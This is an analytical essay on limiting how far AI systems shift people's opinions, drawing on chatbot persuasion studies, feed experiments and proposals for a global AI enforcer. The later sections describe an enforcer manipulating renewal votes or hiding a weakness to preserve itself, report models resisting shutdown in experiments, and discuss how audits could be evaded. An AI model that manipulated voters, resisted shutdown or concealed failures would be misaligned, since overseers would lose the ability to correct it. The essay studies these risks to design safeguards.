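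Existing measurements also provide little evidence about lasting preferences. Most of the statements in the advice study concern what is true or beneficial, not what participants want. Both human experiments measured beliefs immediately after a single chat. Signing a petition or giving up money is stronger evidence than moving a slider, but participants did these things in the same session. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so lasting effects are possible. Finding out whether months of ordinary use change what people care about would require repeated surveys and a comparison group that used a different chatbot or none.

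For now, the measurements are better suited to testing a chatbot before release than to training it. A large human trial can show that one version influences people much more than another, and reviewers can then read the conversations to find out why.

### Warning users during the conversation

Another approach is to help users resist influence as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics, explains them and names the hidden aim they may serve. The researchers tested it on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Participants who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards that aim than those who did not.

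This is a large effect, and achieving it doesn't require predicting how much each reply will change a user's beliefs. A warning can have this effect even though scores for manipulative language barely track belief change, because it also tells users that the chatbot has an aim of its own, which gives them a reason to doubt everything it says. Participants who saw the warnings rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. Since everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, the result can't show how often such warnings would lead people to reject good advice from an honest one.

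### What the laboratories test and restrict

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The April 2026 version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets what the company calls an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. If a model reaches the threshold, the company can release it externally only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release). Possible safeguards include further safety training, monitoring and checks on who is using the model.

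The threshold applies to a model's capabilities and doesn't limit how far a released chatbot may shift its users' views. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm. If a chatbot learned to manipulate because users rewarded it, as in the 2024 simulation, no one would be using it to cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues did test a version of Gemini 3 Pro that wasn't instructed to manipulate, but they still gave it a hidden goal.

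xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes manipulation in an assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Akbulut and colleagues note that documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related concepts.

Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor its human study reports training a model to reduce measured changes in people's beliefs or preferences. The human study uses belief change only to evaluate a model. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that take users' empowerment into account, which would be closer to a penalty, but they don't report training a chatbot with one. Companies may have tried such training without publishing it.

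## From individual users to a whole population

A cap on how far an AI system may shift each person's preferences doesn't cap its effect on a society. Suppose a million people will vote in a referendum, and each person's opinion is their percentage chance of voting yes. The average is 49.8%, so yes should lose by about 498,000 votes to 502,000. Then a chatbot they all use raises each person's chance by half a percentage point. Yes now wins by about 503,000 to 497,000, even though each shift is only half of what a one-point cap would allow.

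The number of votes that a small push changes depends on how many people are close to switching. Suppose instead that voters rate the proposal from 0 to 100 and vote yes if their rating is above 50. A half-point push changes only the votes of people between 49.5 and 50. That is 0.5% of voters if ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and about 1% if they follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If opinion is so divided that only 0.1% of voters are in that range, the same push would leave the result unchanged. Designers therefore can't choose a safe cap per person without knowing how opinions vary across the population.

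A cap on the average shift, such as Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, lets opposite shifts cancel out. Suppose every voter starts with a 50% chance of voting yes, and the chatbot moves half of them up to 55% and half down to 45%. The average is still 50%, but the undecided voters have split into two camps. A one-point cap per person would prevent this split. In a parliamentary election, opposite shifts can also change who wins. A party with 48% of the vote in one district and 70% in another of the same size gains a seat if it rises five points in the first and falls five in the second.

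### What a population-level penalty could count

A penalty could add up the size of everyone's individual shift, whatever its direction. It could instead measure the change in the average opinion, in the whole distribution of opinions, or in the collective decision. One way to compare two distributions is to find the smallest average distance people's opinions would have to move to turn one into the other.

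The table applies these measures to both examples and to a case in which half the voters move from 45% to 55% and the other half move from 55% to 45%. The first three rows are in percentage points.

| What the penalty counts | Everyone moves up 0.5 | Half move up 5, half move down 5 | The halves at 45 and 55 trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual shifts, per person | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average opinion | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
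| Whole distribution | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance that yes wins | Rises from almost 0% to almost 100% | No change | No change |

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, cite a mathematical model in which the last case can occur. Recommendations in the model influence every individual's opinion, but the distribution of opinions across the population can stay the same.

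Only the total of individual shifts reflects all three cases, and capping it could protect the referendum. To overturn a margin of 4,000 votes, the chatbot has to change about 2,000 votes, which means raising people's chances of voting for the losing side by a total of 200,000 percentage points. A cap of 100,000 points on the total would prevent this, while a cap of one point per person would allow up to a million points across a million users. Under the total cap, the average shift allowed per person also shrinks as the system reaches more people, from one point with 100,000 users to 0.1 with a million.

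However, estimates of individual shifts contain errors, and errors in either direction would count as influence. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a system with no influence will appear to shift people by an average of about 4 points, up or down. The population's average and distribution are much easier to estimate, because designers can compare groups of people without knowing how any individual changed.

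A penalty on changed decisions comes closest to what people fear, but it would ignore a chatbot that raised support for yes in a referendum from 40% to 45%, because no would still win. In a very close vote, accurate answers to voters' questions could change the result and incur the full penalty. Designers would also need to know which side would have won without the chatbot, and polls cannot reliably distinguish 49.8% support from 50.2%.

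### Comparing people with and without the system

The most direct way to measure a shift in a population is to withhold the system from a randomly chosen group and later compare that group's opinions with those of users. Small shifts require very large groups. When opinion is split 50–50, each yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n people in each group, the difference between the groups' yes shares has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/n). At the usual 5% significance level, researchers count a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to half a point, or 0.005, gives

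n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000 people per group

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. A shift of just over 0.2 points would be enough to flip the referendum, and detecting a shift of 0.2 points takes about 980,000 people per group. The two groups together would need nearly twice as many people as the country has voters.

Better questions reduce the number of people needed. If people rate the proposal from 0 to 100 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a half-point change takes about 39,000 people per group. Asking the same people before and after reduces this to about 14,000 if their two ratings have a correlation of 0.8. However, researchers would then have to work out how a change in ratings affects votes. Ratings are also needed to detect the split into two camps, because a single yes-or-no question would get 50% yes in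 both groups, however many people answered.

### When the comparison group moves too

People talk to each other, so a system can influence someone who never uses it. Suppose a chatbot directly raises each user's support for a proposal by 0.25 points, and everyone, user or not, also moves by half the average shift among the people they know. If a random 90% of the population uses the chatbot, users move by 0.475 points and non-users by 0.225, so an experiment comparing the two groups would give an estimate of 0.25 points. If everyone used the chatbot, opinion would move by 0.5 points compared with a world without it, which is twice the experiment's estimate.

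Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that the influence of automated accounts may spread to people two or three connections away. Their main concern is thousands of AI-run accounts that pose as independent citizens and agree with one another. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so the apparent consensus can persuade them even if no single account does. A cap on each account's influence would do little to prevent this, because the effect comes from the number of accounts.

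Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing whole towns, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. But people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each additional person from a town adds less information. If 1% of the variation in opinion is between towns, and researchers survey 1,000 people in each, the required sample grows about elevenfold. Detecting a half-point change would then take about 1.7 million people per group, spread across more than 1,700 towns. National news and relatives elsewhere would still connect the towns.

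A system that reaches everyone leaves no comparison group. Designers could introduce it in randomly chosen regions first, but this would measure only the effects that appear before the other regions get it. They could also compare opinion with a forecast based on earlier trends, but a scandal or a rise in prices can easily move opinion by more than half a point, and this comparison can't separate the effects of such events from the system's influence. Some effects also reach users and non-users alike, such as when the system shifts opinion enough for parliament to change a law.

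### Political persuasion by chatbots

Most experiments on AI and political opinion look for effects much larger than half a point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The average shift was 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

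Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but 29.7% of claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Giving them information about the individual user helped much less, adding about 0.4 points.

The same experiments included the kind of belief-change predictor that a penalty on chatbots would need. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to select the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This increased the effect of open-source models by 2.3 points. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Designers could try using a predictor like this to select less persuasive replies. But anyone who can run a small model could use one to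 make the model more persuasive, and a penalty on the major companies' chatbots wouldn't stop them.

A study of voters by Hause Lin and others, published in *Nature* in 2025, found smaller effects in the United States. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

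The American effects had weakened after a month but were still present, and few people changed how they planned to vote (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). A hidden attempt at persuasion might meet less resistance, but people outside a paid study might end the conversation sooner.

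### How long the effects last

In the 2025 UK experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found much more decay over a longer period. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

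An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is small for an individual but could matter in an election. If a quarter of voters had one such conversation, all with chatbots on the same side, the average opinion would be almost half a point higher months later. Applying this to an election assumes that a point on the rating scale corresponds to a point in the chance of voting yes, that the other side has no chatbots, and that people would have these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a system reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

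Earlier influence campaigns show why reach matters. Schroeder and colleagues describe Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Results for chatbots are also mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to individuals nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The larger UK experiments found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but this is a difference of only 3 or 4 points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

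### Changing votes without changing opinions

Chatbots can also change what people do about opinions they already have. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

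The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who did.

This gives a system a way to change a collective decision without shifting anyone's preferences. In the referendum, 498,000 people favour yes and 502,000 favour no. If 70% of each side votes, no wins by 2,800 votes. If a chatbot raises turnout on the yes side to 71%, yes wins by 2,180. A penalty on changes in individual preferences, their average or their distribution would be zero. The experiments don't show how much chatbots could raise turnout, because signing a petition at the end of a paid study is easier than going to a polling station.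 But one percentage point is a small fraction of the effects on signing.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Social media feeds reach people repeatedly, and nobody has to persuade them to start a conversation first. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment they ran with active American users of X in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

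The table shows the effects in percentage points. The first column of results compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with similar people who didn't switch. The second compares people who switched the algorithm off with similar people who kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
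| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party.

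Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while on the algorithmic feed. The feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organizations. New users of the feed began following conservative activists, and people who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Kalra's experiment in India also removed the algorithm and found no change in attitudes.

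If this explanation is right, people who stop using a system are not a good substitute for people who never used it, so a company would have to set aside its comparison group before launch. Another possible explanation is that people had chosen their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological one may react differently to the algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held up, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

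The experiment was also far too small to detect the shift in the referendum. The test of switching the algorithm on had about 600 people per group, so an effect on the question about Trump would have to be nearly seven points to have an 80% chance of detection. Significant results from samples of this size tend to overestimate the true effect, so the real effects may well be smaller than those in the table. The groups for switching the algorithm off were about three times larger, but the estimate for the same question still had a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Such a null result rules out a large effect, but not one that would flip a close vote.

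Other experiments suggest that some changes to social media do affect polarization. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. In another, moving posts with anti-democratic or partisan hostility up or down the feed on X changed how hostile people felt towards the other party. These experiments removed or rearranged specific influences, so they don't measure the effect of a platform's own algorithm. But they show that designers could reduce some harm by changing what a feed ranks highly.

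### Models of users who resist

Researchers also use mathematical models to study how influence spreads through a whole population, because this is hard to measure in experiments. Many of these models build on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people move towards the average opinion of their neighbours in a social network but are also pulled back towards their initial opinion.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add a recommender and let users decide whether to click. Opinions range from −1 to 1. If a user clicks, her next opinion is

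α × initial opinion + β × neighbours' average + (1 − α − β) × recommended item

If she doesn't click, the recommendation has no direct effect on her, and her next opinion is

(α × initial opinion + β × neighbours' average) / (α + β)

A "reactive" user in this model divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number whenever her opinion is too far from her initial one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her initial opinion, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. Users who care enough about keeping their opinions are better off with this strategy than with a fixed rate of clicking, even though they consume less content.

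But she can't avoid influence that reaches her through other people. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, her initial opinion is 0, the recommended content is at 1, and her neighbours have already moved to 0.6. If she clicks, her next opinion is 0.38. If she doesn't, it is 0.225, so refusing to click removes only about 40% of the drift. If she tolerates a drift of at most 0.2, she will stop clicking altogether and still exceed her limit.

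The model makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the user remembers her initial opinion and can tell how far she has moved from it, but gradual influence may prevent this. It also assumes that her initial opinion pulls her back at least as strongly as her neighbours pull her away, so most influence fades once she stops clicking. The mathematical results cover only one reactive user among passive ones and a platform that keeps recommending the same content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh checked their results with simulations, not with data on real people.

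### Recommenders designed to limit clustering

A platform could instead use the social network to keep opinions from separating into clusters. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model users who influence one another, creators who adapt their content to their audience, and a recommender that connects them. A recommender that only maximizes users' immediate satisfaction causes creators' opinions to form clusters. Their alternative takes into account the people within d links of each user in the social network. A higher d produces fewer clusters but satisfies users less.

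They measure clustering with the silhouette coefficient. For each user, a is the average distance to others in her own cluster, b is the average distance to users in the nearest other cluster, and the coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.8, which indicates clearly separate clusters. The average over all users measures clustering in the population.

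This measure would detect a population splitting into two camps, but not one in which everyone moves half a point in the same direction, because the distances between people stay the same. A system that limits clustering could therefore still change the result of the referendum. Such a system also reduces clustering by deliberately steering how opinions develop, so a penalty on individual shifts might apply to it.

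The measured loss of satisfaction also depends on how Schüepp and colleagues define satisfaction. They define it as the closeness of content to a user's existing opinion, so a user in their model can never enjoy an article that challenges her. If real users sometimes do, reducing clusters would lower satisfaction less than the model predicts. The model's recommender also has to know everyone's opinions and social connections, which real platforms can only infer. Designers who use such a model should test it over time, since De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a correction applied at a single point may fail while the feedback between users and the recommender continues.

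## Applying the penalty to an AI enforcer with a narrow mandate

Several writers have proposed AI enforcers that would uphold a few rules worldwide. Nobody has built one, and no known experiment has tested a limit on preference shifts on a similar system. Claims about how a penalty would work on an enforcer are therefore inferences from the proposals and from research on recommenders, chatbots and simple simulated agents.

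### What the proposals include and omit

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from "night-watchman state", a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft. The watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crimes to national governments. It would stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might defeat it. It would also block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its creators agreed on in advance. Neyman suggests that amending its duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers.

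The watchman would limit some of countries' influence on each other, for example by preventing extortion in negotiations. But Neyman sets no limit on the watchman's own influence over public opinion. A reader who commented on the proposal worried about AI-assisted propaganda between the US and China, and noted that legitimate and illegitimate influence are hard to tell apart. The watchman's own statements would raise the same problem, especially in a variation where countries refuse to give it enough force to stop an invasion and it has to keep the peace through diplomacy, relying mainly on persuasion.

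Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, asks whether institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It concludes that they could, once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could store copies of its goals in many places, test its AI systems and reset any that drifted. The paper also says it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

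Finnveden and colleagues also discuss whether such an institution would need to control ideas. Authoritarian governments often restrict ideas, but they depend on soldiers and officials who might change sides. An institution staffed by loyal AI systems would have little reason to do so, unless some ideas could destabilize the AI systems or help people build threatening technologies. They add that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. They don't discuss whether the institution might persuade the voters.

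An older proposal comes closer to a limit on influence. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system somewhat smarter than people that would protect them from dangerous technology and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. A commenter on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a forum post about this idea, objected that people's opposition depends on how the AI presents an action. The AI could also split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, and most people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. Goertzel's rule therefore does little to protect the public opinion it relies on from the AI's influence.

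### How public support affects the enforcer's success

An enforcer could gain from public support through this chain:

statements and actions → opinion of the enforcer → cooperation and renewal → later enforcement → reward

The enforcer has a reason to influence people if it needs them to report suspicious laboratories or needs governments to open military sites. This reason is weaker if, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, an institution that can do every essential task with its own AI systems doesn't need human help. The enforcer would still have a reason to influence people if its mandate had to be renewed. Giving people the right to repeal the mandate has the same effect, because an enforcer that nobody can dismiss has less to gain from being popular.

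Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably act to prevent a press. A repeal vote resembles a button that needs many people to press it, and persuading voters is one way to prevent a press. An enforcer would need to discriminate among options and be patient over time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that, in such theorems, these traits make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

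Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has manipulated the button. A penalty on influence is meant to make this assumption false.

Thorstad argues that such results need many further assumptions before they show that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down. For example, an agent might also have the goal of respecting human preferences, which could outweigh its interest in staying on. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen language models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88–95% of runs after a warning that the next step would shut them down. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them. The third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72% of runs, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three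 leading models by explaining how to comply. An enforcer that obeyed every vote could still persuade people never to vote against it, which these experiments did not test.

### A penalty, a cap and a path-specific objective

Suppose an enforcer's reward is the number of attacks it prevents. It prevents 10 per term and has a 50% chance of renewal at the end of each term. At the start of any term, it can expect to prevent 20 more attacks (10 + 5 + 2.5 + ...).

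Before the next vote, the enforcer could run a campaign that raises its support by two points and its chance of renewal to 70%. The campaign would prevent no attacks this term, but the extra 20% chance of further terms is worth 0.2 × 20, or 4. The enforcer has also discovered a weakness in its protection. If it told the public, people would take precautions that prevented three more attacks this term. But its support would fall by two points and its chance of renewal to 30%, which would reduce the expected value of further terms by 4 and leave a net loss of 1.

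The table shows how much each choice changes the enforcer's score. The penalty is 2.5 for each point of support gained or lost. The path-specific objective treats opinion of the enforcer as the delicate state and calculates the score as if the chance of renewal stayed at 50%.

| Choice before the vote | No safeguard | Penalty | Cap of one point | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for renewal | +4 | −1 | Not allowed | 0 |
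| Admit the weakness | −1 | −6 | Not allowed | +3 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty and the cap both stop the campaign, but they also discourage or forbid the admission. Penalizing only shifts in the enforcer's favour would bring the score for the admission back to −1, so the enforcer would still hide the weakness. With the path-specific objective, the enforcer gains nothing from the campaign and 3 from admitting the weakness.

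The right size for the penalty also depends on how valuable the enforcer's work is. If the enforcer prevented 100 attacks per term, the same campaign would be worth 40, and a penalty of 5 would not deter it. The proposals give enforcers the job of preventing catastrophes, so the reward weighed against the penalty would be very large.

A cap doesn't have this problem, but it has to apply to the right people. Under Neyman's consensus rule, the enforcer can avoid being retired by winning over a single major power. Suppose five powers have to agree to retire it, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the enforcer reduces one government's chance of agreeing to 50%, the chance that all five agree falls to 33%. It might do this by influencing a few dozen officials, which would hardly affect any measure of world opinion.

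A path-specific objective fits a narrow mandate better. Farquhar and colleagues mention that designers may leave part of the world out of an agent's reward to keep its role separate from others, just as a judge may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. An enforcer trained this way would not consider its own renewal when making decisions.

Designers would still have to define the delicate state narrowly. In one of Neyman's examples, the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns that the invasion will fail. If Russia doesn't back down, the watchman destroys its weapons without hurting anyone. The warning works by changing a government's beliefs, so an objective that treated all political beliefs as delicate would give the watchman no credit for a successful warning and no reason to try one before using force. The beliefs a warning should change also overlap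 with those the penalty should protect, because a government that has learned it can't defeat the watchman may conclude that it can't retire the watchman either.

An enforcer with no incentive to change people's preferences could still change them as a side effect. A reader of Neyman's proposal argued that training would probably give the watchman values besides peacekeeping, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. It might favour one side in what it says without seeking any advantage. Renewal votes could also select for influence, much as copying the best-scoring learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If countries kept the versions that won votes and replaced those that lost, they could end up with versions that happen to make people grateful or afraid.

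### Peace changes what people want

Feeling safe changes what people want. Suppose that 70% of voters would want high military spending in a world without the enforcer, but only 40% want it after twenty years of peace with the enforcer in place. A penalty that used the world without the enforcer as its baseline would count a 30-point shift, although the enforcer may have caused all of it by carrying out its mandate. The enforcer could reduce this penalty by publicizing threats until people felt less safe, which would be a form of offsetting on the scale of a whole society.

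Nobody could check the 70% figure either, since an enforcer that protects everyone leaves no comparison group. The major powers could introduce it region by region, but countries still waiting for it would soon feel the effects of their neighbours' disarmament. Surveys from before the enforcer would become less relevant each year. A simulation would have to predict which wars would have broken out and how people would have reacted to them.

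A more practical baseline might be a quiet enforcer, which would enforce the rules in the same way but leave all communication to an independent office that published a plain record of the enforcer's actions. Suppose 35% of people would support having an enforcer if none had ever existed, 55% would support a quiet one, and 62% support the actual one. The shift in support is 27 points relative to a world without an enforcer, but only 7 relative to a world with a quiet one. Those 7 points are due to what the enforcer says, and the other 20 to living under its protection.

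Designers could partly test this by sending the enforcer's own statements to some towns, chosen at random, and only the plain record to others, while everyone stayed protected. The experiment would need a huge sample, and there are too few heads of government to measure influence on them this way.

Another weakness of the quiet baseline is that it accepts every effect of enforcement itself, so an enforcer could carry out a spectacular raid the week before a vote when a discreet one a month earlier would have worked. Some of the 20 points might also reflect dependence. Countries that have dismantled their armies may support the enforcer because they can no longer protect themselves without it.

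### When a limit forbids explanation

People under an enforcer's power need to know why it acts. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power to govern is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is legitimate and that those who use it have proper authority. Those in power must therefore give explanations. Suppose the enforcer destroys a laboratory where someone was making a dangerous virus. A good explanation might raise support for the enforcer by three points, so a one-point cap on such shifts would forbid it. A five-point cap would allow the explanation, but it would also allow propaganda that could decide a close vote.

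Silence can be wrong for another reason. The computer scientists Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have proposed a standard called shutdown instructability. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the standard requires, among other things, that a system ensure people order a shutdown whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. A failing enforcer would therefore have to tell people that it was failing, even if its support collapsed as a result. A limit that treats gains and losses of support alike would prevent it from telling them.

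Lazar also distinguishes a justified understanding of a decision from the feeling of understanding it. Designers could therefore judge explanations by what people learn from them. After reading about the laboratory, people should be able to say which rule the enforcer applied, what evidence it had and how they could challenge the decision. Equally informative explanations would score the same whether they raised or lowered support for the enforcer. This test would still miss selective honesty, because an enforcer could explain its successes clearly and bury its mistakes in technical reports. Someone else would have to choose which decisions it explained.

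### Who could measure its influence?

Estimating how a superintelligence influences people might require another system of similar ability. But Neyman's watchman would either stop others from building comparable systems or audit those systems first to make sure they couldn't obstruct it. The rule that keeps the peace would therefore also prevent the most capable independent auditors from being built, or put them under the watchman's supervision.

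Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to check an AI system's loyalty. Testers could place copies of it in simulated situations, look for suspicious reasoning in its internal computations and reset it to an earlier version. To test for political steering, they could put one copy in a simulation with a renewal vote approaching and another in a simulation without one. If the first copy described the same events in a way more favourable to itself than the second did, the testers would have evidence that it was trying to win votes.

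These methods work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, because a more capable system may recognize the test. For a slightly stronger system, Finnveden and colleagues suggest using many testers with more computing power. These limits on testing would favour an enforcer of roughly human ability, which Finnveden and colleagues consider sufficient for a stable institution. Neyman wants the watchman to keep improving itself so that other AI systems can safely become more capable, but each improvement would make the watchman harder for people to audit.

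The enforcer's dominance also affects how easily people's beliefs change. Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that political beliefs are fairly stable depends on people having many competing influences. Suppose a person's opinion is the average of twenty equally strong influences. If one shifts by 40 points, her opinion shifts by 2. If the enforcer instead accounts for half of the total influence, the same shift by the enforcer moves her opinion by 20 points.

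A narrow enforcer that said little might affect people's politics less than a popular chatbot does, since people would still have families, parties and newspapers. But Neyman expects people to make the big decisions after the enforcer's arrival with the help of highly capable AI advisers. If the enforcer had audited all of these advisers, they might share its assumptions about what is dangerous, so a person could consult ten of them and effectively get one opinion. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that worldwide institutions may last longer because they face no outside competition. Under a global enforcer, people couldn't look to other countries to see what life is like without one.

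### Protecting only opinions about the enforcer

Designers could penalize shifts in only a few opinions, such as whether the enforcer is doing its job well, whether its powers should change and whether its mandate should continue. The enforcer would then incur no penalty when peace led people to want smaller armies. A short survey could measure the chosen opinions, and a baseline for them would be much easier to write than one for everything people want.

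But other opinions affect the vote too. An enforcer could raise support for its mandate by making people more afraid of bioterrorism or more suspicious of a rival country, without mentioning itself. A survey about the mandate would detect the change in support, but a path-specific objective might miss it if designers had left fear out of the causal diagram. The electorate could also change while each voter's opinion stayed the same. *Persistent Path-Dependence* predicts that most future beings will be AIs with preferences chosen by their designers. If these AIs could vote, their designers could decide the outcome.

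The people who draw up the list of protected opinions decide which shifts are acceptable. If they finish the list before the enforcer starts operating, the enforcer can't have influenced their choices. But later generations will want to revise the list, and because they will have grown up under the enforcer, it may have influenced the changes they want.

### Restricting how it communicates

Another approach limits the enforcer's actions instead of measuring its effects. The enforcer would be allowed to publish reports in a fixed format, issue emergency warnings and publicly answer questions from official bodies, but not to hold private conversations, tailor messages to individuals, run advertisements or pay others to speak for it. Neyman suggests that the watchman might take part in the world economy to gain resources, so the rules would also have to stop it from buying media companies or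 funding political parties.

Auditors can check such rules without knowing what anyone would otherwise have believed. The rules would also block the long conversations that moved opinions in the chatbot experiments. But they would rule out the version of the watchman that relies on diplomacy, because much diplomacy happens in private. They also wouldn't stop the enforcer from sending political messages through its actions. It could time its raids or choose which of two plots to expose first, and surveillance would give it many embarrassing facts to reveal.

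Under these restrictions, people approve a list of channels in advance and don't have to judge each shift. The enforcer could most easily influence them by requesting exceptions. During an emergency it might ask to speak to citizens directly, and it would be the main source of information about how serious the emergency was. An exception that ended automatically after a few days would limit this risk.

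### Leaving measurement and approval to people

Independent human bodies could run the surveys, write the plain record and decide whether a shift in opinion was acceptable. In one of Neyman's variations, one system decides how to keep the peace, another checks that its decisions are within the mandate, and a third carries them out. People could take over the checking, or at least have the final say in it.

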